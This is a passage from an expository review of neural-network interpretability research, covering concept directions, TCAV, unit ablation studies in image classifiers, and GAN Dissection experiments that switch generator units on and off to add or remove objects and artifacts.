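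This applies to every unit that the task "uses", meaning that the unit's input crosses zero for some of the task's images and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the fewest such units a network needs to solve it. On a hard enough task, all of a layer's units have to match, apart from their order and scale. This result supports the idea that units are not arbitrary directions, but it does not involve human concepts, so two networks could share a unit that responds to something nobody has a word for.

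### Combining units to find a concept

Even if training favours single units, a layer may not have enough of them. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argued that a network usually needs far more concepts to make sense of a complex scene than a layer has units. Broden, for example, has more than four concepts for every unit in AlexNet's fifth layer. The network may not need all of them, but if it needs even a quarter, it has to represent some with combinations of units.

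Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single unit for each concept with a learned combination of all the units in the layer. They first made a mask for each unit in nearly the same way as network dissection. They then learned one weight per unit for each concept:

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit k's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the combination marks a position as showing the concept if that value is above one half, which happens when the sum is above zero. For "dog", a fur unit might get a weight of 1.0, a muzzle unit 0.8 and a cat-face unit −1.5. A position with fur and a muzzle then scores 1.8 and is marked as dog. If the position has fur and a cat's face instead, the score is −0.5, so it isn't marked.

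They did this for the 682 concepts with outlines in Broden. In a second task, they used the units' average activations to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, which let them include scenes and textures. In each task, they learned the weights and chose the best single unit on one set of images, then tested the combination and the single unit on another. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

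| AlexNet layer | Outlining the concept | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The exceptions seem to come mostly from a shortage of data. In the fifth layer, the combination did worse than the single unit on 133 concepts in the second task, and 103 of these appeared in at most 20 training images. With so few examples, the learned weights fitted the training images too closely. In the outlining task, the combinations also had trouble with objects that covered less than 1 per cent of the image.

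For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single units. Part of this gain probably comes from mask size. As in network dissection, a single unit's mask is too small to cover much of a common colour, but a combination can join the masks of many units. Fong and Vedaldi also measured IoU only on images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images did not lower the score. The second task has neither problem, since it uses average activations and includes images without the concept, and combinations usually did better there too.

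To see how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and relearned the weights for those. In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The high number for colours fits the explanation about mask size. When the task was to decide whether a concept was present, results for scenes were close to their best with about 15 units, and results for most other categories stopped improving by 50. Agrawal and colleagues had found similar numbers for object classes in 2014.

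Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same unit was the best choice for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of the units were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task and at least 30 in the other task. Some sharing is unavoidable, because the first layer of their version of AlexNet has 64 units for 682 concepts, or about 11 concepts per unit. But the sharing was uneven, and in most layers many units were not the best choice for any concept.

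Some shared units respond to related things. Unit 66 in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi thought it might represent the torso of a farm animal. If so, a better label would solve the problem. Their count does not distinguish units like this from units that respond to several unrelated things.

Networks trained without human labels seem to spread concepts over more units than networks trained on labels do. Network dissection found few object detectors in them, but it misses much of the information they contain about objects. Fong and Vedaldi tested five such networks and found that combinations of units scored five to six times as high as single units, compared with two to four times for networks trained on labels.

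For 82 per cent of the concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer, units that scored well alone still tended to get larger weights in the combination. A unit's dissection score is therefore a useful clue to its weight, even when the unit alone is a poor match for the concept.

### Concept activation vectors

Once a concept has a list of weights, a researcher can study the direction they define without naming any unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method based on this idea, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. Unlike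 the directions in Net2Vec, it has a separate weight for each unit at each position in the image.

The method then measures how much the score for a class, such as zebra, would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. For an image x, this is the slope S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) is the layer's activations, h computes the zebra score from them and v is the concept activation vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive, so it is 0.8 if S is positive for 80 of 100 images.

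Even a meaningless set of images gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The user can test any concept that a set of images can show, including abstract ones. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. But someone has to think of the concept first, as with the list of concepts in network dissection.

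### How a unit can beat random directions and still lose

Kim and colleagues cite both Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues in support of using directions. Those two groups disagreed about random directions, but neither group's results rule out that a well-chosen direction could match a concept better than any unit does.

Suppose a layer has 256 units and represents "dog" along a direction with a weight of 0.6 on one unit and 0.2 on each of 16 others. This direction has a length of 1, because 0.36 + 16 × 0.04 = 1. If a dog in the image raises the activation along this direction by 10, the main dog unit rises by 6. The activation along a random direction typically changes by only about 0.6, because a random direction of length 1 in 256 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/16 with any given direction.

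In this layer, a random rotation would destroy a good dog detector, just as it did in AlexNet. But the main unit carries only 36 per cent of the signal, measured by squared weights, and the other 16 units carry the rest. The rotation experiment therefore shows that units are closer to concepts than random directions are, but not that a single unit represents a whole concept. It also can't show whether the dog unit helps to represent cats, because network dissection gives each direction only the label that fits it best.

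Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) compared units with chosen directions more directly in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. They also rotated whole layers, but instead of drawing the rotation at random, they used a program to learn one, without concept labels, in which only a few directions respond strongly at each position. In four networks, the learned directions had a higher total IoU on Broden than the single units did. The result for the variety of concepts was less clear, since the two scored about the same in VGG-16. The comparison also gave the learned directions an advantage, because the program learned their thresholds, while the units had the fixed 0.5 per cent threshold.

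By 2022, many researchers preferred studying directions to studying single neurons. A main reason, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now commonly explain this by superposition.

A single direction can also be too simple a description of a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) studied six newer networks, three of them transformers rather than convolutional networks. In its example images from EfficientNet, one of the convolutional networks, single units gave the poorest outlines, and combinations of 16 units did worse than combinations of all units. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged single units, because it marked every position where a unit's activation was above zero instead of applying network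 dissection's strict threshold.

Mikriukov and colleagues then learned a separate direction for each image of a concept and grouped similar directions. In two networks that locate objects, the directions for "car" included separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Some directions for cars also fell in the same groups as those for trucks and buses, partly because people had labelled similar vehicles differently.

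## Does a classifier use the units that carry labels?

Network dissection shows that a unit's activity correlates with a concept, but not that the network uses the unit. If a unit responds to beds but the next layer multiplies its output by weights close to zero, the unit could have a high IoU and the label "bed", yet the network would recognise bedrooms just as well without it.

Researchers test whether a classifier uses a unit by ablating it, which means forcing its output to zero and leaving the rest of the network as it is. They then measure what gets worse. If the network becomes worse at recognising bedrooms, it was relying on something the unit carried. Two groups ran such tests in 2018 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they measured different kinds of damage.

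### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mostly to one class matter more than other units. The team, at DeepMind, scored each unit with a class selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any one class, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

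They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much this raised the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on test images.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that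 studying networks through such units "may be misleading".

A unit can match a concept well without being selective for a class, so this result does not necessarily undermine unit labelling. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that responded equally to all six and to nothing else would be a perfect animal detector, but its class selectivity would be only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their result might not apply to units selective for features.

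Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that selective units in early layers matter little because other units can replace them. They generated an image to excite each unit, then counted how many other units in the layer responded to it more strongly than that unit did. In a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more of these potential substitutes, especially in the early layers, but this pattern did not appear in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The count compares raw activations, so a unit with generally larger outputs can look like a substitute when it isn't one.

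### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy on each class separately. One unit in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

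These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms together lost 38 points, which lowers the average by only 38/365 ≈ 0.1 points. A unit can therefore be very important for a few classes and hardly affect overall accuracy. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is missing, which offsets some of the loss.

The bed unit was one of many with this effect. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal in the three layers tested lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

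Each class had only 200 test images, so the worst-hit of the 365 classes would always show some damage by chance. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the MIT group's earlier experiment, and removed the new directions one at a time. Removing units damaged the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did, both in AlexNet and in an 18-layer ResNet.

They also confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. However, removing these units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Removing units with a higher IoU also did more damage to the worst-hit class, but this correlation was weaker.

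Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's concept scores could predict which class would lose the most accuracy when that unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class out of 365 in 38.7 per cent of cases. Although most of its predictions were wrong, a unit's concept scores thus carry a good deal of information about what the network uses the unit for.

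How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with 50 per cent dropout on the fifth layer, removing any one of that layer's units afterwards reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class much less than it did without dropout. The layer also had fewer labelled units, and the network was about 2 percentage points less accurate.

Researchers have since found a similar pattern outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model hurt classification more than removing random ones. But removing the neurons for country and pop music improved accuracy on those genres.

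### Which units recognise a ski resort?

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues extended the test from single units to groups, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They measured how well the network could tell one scene class from all the others by its balanced accuracy, which is 50 per cent for guessing. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one alone lowered this accuracy. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removal of groups on new images, so the results do not simply reflect chance patterns in the training images.

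The four most important units for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort, balanced accuracy | All 365 classes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resort images, and 53.5 per cent means it recognises only about 7 per cent. Losing 20 units therefore almost removed its ability to recognise ski resorts, while its accuracy over all classes fell by less than a percentage point.

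Other classes gave similar results. On average over the 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 units reduced it by only 3.6 points. The network seems to recognise each scene mainly from a small set of units in the layer.

Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes had a given unit among their four most important. Units important to many classes had higher IoUs on average than units important to one class or none. This fits the idea that the network reuses concepts. A tree unit, for example, can help to recognise ski resorts, parks and forests. Such a unit would have low class selectivity, which is another reason why the index of Morcos and colleagues is a poor measure of whether a unit matches a concept.

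How common the concepts are may explain part of the link. A concept that appears in many scenes can help with many classes, while a very rare one can't reach a high IoU. The finding also seems to conflict with the 2018 result that removing units with higher IoUs did less damage to overall accuracy. The two studies used different networks and measures of importance, so neither refutes the other, but interpretable units are not always the important ones.

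The same paper examined adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. One attack made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class or the false one.

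This supports the ablation results, since the attack found the same units without using the ranking. The evidence is not entirely independent, because an attack can only succeed by changing activations that affect the answer. The attack also exposes a weakness in the labels, because a "bed" unit can respond strongly to a pattern in which nobody would see a bed.

### Training networks to be less selective

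Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it learned to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The mean covers all the convolutional layers.

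In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced mean selectivity to 0.12 and returned accuracy to about its original level. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25 per cent in the 18-layer network.

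The penalty might have moved class selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective, so the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. Selectivity may therefore have moved into combinations in those layers, which is where most object units appear.

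Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their results support this for the networks they trained, but don't show that ordinary networks don't use their selective units. A network that has learned a bed unit may depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if a network trained without one can recognise them another way. Like the earlier study, theirs measured selectivity for classes, not concepts.

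Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested neurons selective for noise rather than for a class. They studied SARMAE, a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, and found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise in these images. They then ran the model on a noisy image and reset these neurons to the values they had on a clean copy. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, increasing the quality lost to noise by 2.5 per cent.

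Singh and Krishna chose 64 other neurons in the first layer of this kind by estimating how much each would affect the result, then tested them on new scenes. Resetting these neurons recovered 44.1 per cent, and 96.5 per cent of that gain remained when they held the speckle neurons at their noisy values. In this test, the neurons that responded most clearly to the noise contributed little to repairing its effects.

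### Is zero a neutral value?

Zero is a normal output for many ReLU units. A bed unit outputs zero for most pictures without beds, so setting it to zero may have the same effect on the next layer as the absence of a bed. But in a photograph of a bedroom, the units for pillows and lamps stay active, and the later layers may never have received that combination during training. Some of the damage could come from the unusual combination rather than from the loss of information about beds.

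*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing some of a layer's values can easily produce a combination that does not occur naturally. Suppose two units' natural values for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Such a change is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use, particularly if that pathway produces the result the researcher expected.

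Instead of setting a unit to zero (zero ablation), researchers can set it to its average output (mean ablation). Mean ablation removes only the unit's variation from one input to the next, while zero ablation also removes its average, according to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). Morcos and colleagues nevertheless found that mean ablation did more damage when they removed many units from their CIFAR-10 networks. This may be because the average can be a less typical output than zero. If a unit usually outputs 0 and occasionally 10, with an average of 0.5, mean ablation gives the next layer a faint signal that the unit rarely produces by itself.

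The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with values from a contrasting input in one language model. With all three methods, ablating the neurons for a subject area hurt performance in that area more than ablating the neurons for other areas did.

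Even a sensible replacement value can cause damage just by disturbing a sensitive part of the network. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on whole blocks of layers in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from a change of the same size whose values they had shuffled among the channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, the resulting accuracies differed by less than 0.05 points on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the content of the block mattered there.

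Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, which partly controls for the size of the change. A rotation preserves the layer's total squared activation, so removing a random direction changes the layer as much, on average, as removing a unit. But activation varies more between units than between random directions, and the units whose removal did the most damage may have been the most active. Comparing the removal of each labelled unit with an equally large change to the layer would settle this.

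### Other units can hide the damage

Single-unit scores miss two kinds of relationship between units. Suppose two units both respond to beds, and either is enough to recognise a bedroom. Removing one doesn't affect performance, so each appears useless, but removing both makes the network fail to recognise bedrooms. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes the reverse case, in which two neurons each carry no information about the class but determine it together.

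Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, dealt with this by testing each unit in many different company. They scored a unit i by its average contribution when added to a random selection S of the other units:

φᵢ = average of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

V is the network's accuracy with only the listed units working and the rest fixed at their average outputs. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 convolutional units, removing the 10 with the highest scores reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random units had no effect. Some small groups of units therefore have a large effect on overall accuracy, although the single-unit tests of 2018 found no individual unit with a large effect in the networks they covered.

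Recent work on language models suggests that such interactions are common. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that eight known backup components in GPT-2 small ranked near the bottom for importance when removed alone, but near the top once the three main components were already missing. Kousar and Zia found a related effect in vision, where removing all blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

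Some apparent compensation may already be present before a component is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found components in four language models that counteract a stronger component even when the model is intact. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score for an answer, and another subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first adds. The net effect is 6. Removing the first component therefore lowers the score by 6, rather than the 10 it contributed directly, without any other component switching on to make up the difference.

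A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant. A large effect is better evidence that the network uses the unit, provided that removing comparable units does less harm and the researcher measures the damage on images that weren't used to choose the unit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends both precautions for language models, along with a continuous measure of performance. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so it can stay the same when the network becomes less confident.

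### Twenty units for a class

The ski resort experiment uses separate test images, as required, and its effects are large. It is good evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each class, but much weaker evidence that each of those units stands for one concept.

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for each class by how much damage removing them caused, without using their labels, so the result would be the same if every label were wrong. Classes also share units. There are 365 classes and only 512 units, so each unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes on average. This could mean that a snow unit helps with every snowy scene, or that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Ablation removes all of a unit's functions at once, so telling these possibilities apart requires further tests.

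A scene classifier also has no output for snow. Removing a "snow" unit can show that the network needs it to recognise ski resorts, but not whether the unit contributes by detecting snow, large white areas or something else that ski resorts have in common. Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can switch off units for an object and see whether that object disappears from the picture.

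## What happens when labelled units in an image generator are switched on or off?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of unlabelled photographs to produce images that resemble them. Its generator network turns a list of random numbers into an image, and its discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more of them. After training, the generator can produce a new image from each new list of numbers.

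The MIT group mostly studied Progressive GANs, a design from 2018. The designers had already trained each generator on a single kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens. Each generator turns 512 random numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The fourth layer has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 activation map, so one position in the map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the image.

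Units in an image generator fire before the image exists and help produce it, whereas units in a classifier respond to a photograph they are given. Bau and colleagues (2020) describe a generator unit that is active where lampshades will appear. Calling it a "lampshade unit" is therefore a claim that it helps produce lampshades, which a researcher can test by changing the unit and looking at the resulting image.

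### Matching units to generated objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) adapted network dissection to generators. They generated images, used a segmentation model to find the trees, sofas and other objects in them, and labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, as before.

Unlike the 2017 method, the team chose a separate threshold t for each pair of unit and concept, picking the value that maximised I/H. I is the mutual information between "the unit exceeds t here" and "the concept is here", or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is the total uncertainty in the two together. A unit's mask could therefore be as large as the concept required, which removed the upper limit on the IoU of common concepts. A unit counted as matching a class if its IoU was above 0.05 and its mask was right for more than 75 per cent of pixels.

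One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. A unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. In classifiers, units for whole objects appear mainly in the last layers. The difference makes sense because a generator's last layers must produce the pixels of objects that earlier layers have already set up.

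The team also compared three versions of the Progressive GAN design. One improvement, giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images, made the generated images more realistic, and units matched over 40 per cent more kinds of objects, parts and materials. A second improvement, rescaling the activations at each position, raised the number of matching units by 19 per cent.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the image regions that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. They collected five to nine descriptions per unit. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and workers judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. In 104 cases, the label was the word the workers had used, and most of the others were close, such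 as "ottoman" instead of "sofa".

This is better than the 71 per cent for AlexNet's fifth layer, but it excludes the 311 units (61 per cent of the layer) that workers could not describe consistently. Workers rejected five labels because they saw only each unit's top 20 images. For example, they called one unit "sofa", but over 1,000 images it matched ceilings better. Another 47 units had a consistent description but no confident label. One was active for the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation model had no label.

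### Measuring what a set of units causes

A unit can match trees well without helping to produce them. To test this, the team forced units off and on. Let r be a layer's activations and f the rest of the generator, so that the image is x = f(r). Ablating a set of units U gives the image xₐ. Inserting them, which means setting them to constants k, gives the image xᵢ. For doors, k holds each unit's average activation at positions where generated images show a door. The average causal effect (ACE) of the set is

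δ = average of s(xᵢ) − average of s(xₐ)

Here s is the share of the affected area in which the segmentation model finds the object, averaged over many random images and positions. The team also divided the result by the object's usual share, because rare objects would otherwise always score low. Suppose trees usually cover 20 per cent of the area, 32 per cent after insertion and 8 per cent after ablation. Then δ = 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.24, or 0.24/0.20 = 1.2 after the adjustment. Units that are active where trees appear but do not help to produce them would score close to zero, however high their IoU.

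Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for the set of units with the largest effect. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, which is too many to try, so they gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation changes the unit's activation r to (1 − α)r, and partial insertion changes it to αk + (1 − α)r, where k is the value being inserted. If r is 4, k is 8 and α is 0.25, ablation gives 3 and insertion gives 5.

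An optimiser then adjusts all 512 values of α to minimise

−δ + λ‖α‖

‖α‖ is the length of the vector of α values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that length. The penalty pushes α towards zero for units that add little to the effect. The search starts with each unit's α proportional to its IoU. Most positions in a picture of a church could never contain a door, so half of the positions used in the search already show the object, and the other half would show it if every unit were set to k. At the end, the team keeps the 20 units with the highest α.

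### Trees, windows and doors

For trees, Bau and colleagues used a simpler method in the 2020 paper, ranking the units of a church generator by IoU alone. They ablated the top 20 units in layer 4 (4 per cent of the layer) and measured the result on 10,000 images. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent, while buildings stayed the same. These units clearly help to produce trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained after the ablation.

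Where trees disappeared, the pictures showed the walls and windows of the buildings behind them. Bau and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the generator has a structured model of the scene, including parts not visible in the final picture. Alternatively, the later layers, without any signal for a tree, might have produced whatever usually appears next to a wall. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to check whether the activations in layer 4 already determine the details of the hidden wall.

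In the 2018 study, switching off the 20 units with the largest effect on people removed most of the people from pictures of conference rooms. The same method also removed most curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and fewer but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other kinds of scene, and sometimes a painting appeared in their place. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

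Bau and colleagues suggested that this reflects how optional the generator has learned each object to be. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator has seen few examples without them. A simpler explanation is that common objects depend on more units, so removing 20 leaves enough others to produce the object. In the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables. Removing more chair units would help decide between these explanations, but it might also damage the rest of the picture.

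The effect of switching on a unit depends on what surrounds it in the picture. The team switched on the same 20 door units at one position at a time in pictures of churches. On buildings, this often produced a door whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. It worked particularly well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, it almost never produced a door. The 2020 paper reports the same result from repeating the test at every position in 10,000 images.

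The team followed the signal through the later layers. The change grew from layer to layer, up to layer 12, and affected the final features more near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a talk, describes the door as "vetoed by later layers" when it doesn't fit the context. How the layers do this remained an open question. The label "door" is therefore incomplete, because what the 20 units produce also depends on the activity of the units around them.

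These effects were strong enough to support a drawing program, GANpaint. A user picks a concept, such as "door" or "dome", and brushes over part of a generated picture. The program switches on 20 units for that concept under the brush, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. Painting a dome over a steeple replaces the steeple with a dome. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), on the project page for *GAN Dissection*, present this as evidence that generators to some extent build scenes from objects and do not just reproduce memorised images. The evidence is good, because the same units produced different doors on different buildings.

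### Repairing faulty images

Generators sometimes produce smeared textures or impossible shapes, which researchers call artifacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit in layer 4 and picked out 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts. This took a person about ten minutes. They then switched off these 20 "artifact units".

They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as another network represents them. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

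| Change to the generator | FID | Raters who found the changed image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | not applicable |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units shows that the choice of units mattered. However, the team tested the repair on 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units. Ordinary images would probably improve less, since many have little to repair.

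The appendix to *GAN Dissection* also describes an automatic way to find artifact units. For each unit, a program takes the 10,000 images that activate it most, out of 200,000, and computes their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among those that people had picked. Ablating the 20 worst units lowered the FID to 27.6, nearly as much as ablating the 20 that people had picked, and ablating all 30 units from the two lists lowered it to 26.1.

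In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) compared the automatic method with their own on three Progressive GANs. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or faulty and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. A heatmap showed which region of each faulty image the classifier relied on, and they scored each unit by the IoU between its activation and this region. They either ablated the highest-scoring units in one layer or weakened such units in several successive layers. The table shows the FID of 1,000 faulty images from each generator.

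| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen with the classifier ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units weakened in successive layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| For comparison: normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method from 2018 improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse than random ablation did. This test may not exactly repeat the earlier one, because Tousi and colleagues report ablating 20 per cent of units throughout their experiments, which would be about 100 units in a layer of 512. Ablating that many units might also explain why random ablation did harm in this test but not in 2018.

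Their closer look at the church generator helps to explain why ablating a few units doesn't repair every fault. Several units produced the same kind of artifact, so the team had to remove all of them. One texture error remained after both automatic methods had removed their top 20 units, but disappeared when the team removed 15 units they had picked by hand. Some units were active for a mixture of things, and removing more units gradually spoiled the trees and the church too. Even the best method had side effects, such as removing people's glasses when the fault was in the background. After the repair, people judged only about half of the faulty images to be normal.

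*An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) later proposed a way to detect and correct such images using the generator's activations, with no hand-labelled examples.

### One unit or many?

The generator experiments show directly what labelled units do, but mostly for groups of units. The tree, door and window experiments and GANpaint all changed 20 units at a time. If switching off 20 units removes half of the trees, some of those units may account for most of the effect and others for none.

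Many units also shared a label. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. The IoU scores can't show whether these units were partly interchangeable or produced different parts or types of sofa, in which case "sofa" is too broad a label for each of them.

A unit can have a good label even when the generator doesn't need that unit to produce the object. Unit 314 in a kitchen generator matched parts of windows. Bau and colleagues used its highest activation to predict whether a picture would contain a large window, and were right 78.2 per cent of the time. But the generator often produced large windows when the unit was inactive, so other units could presumably produce them too.

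In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) also concluded from interventions that generators are modular, with each module a group of internal variables.

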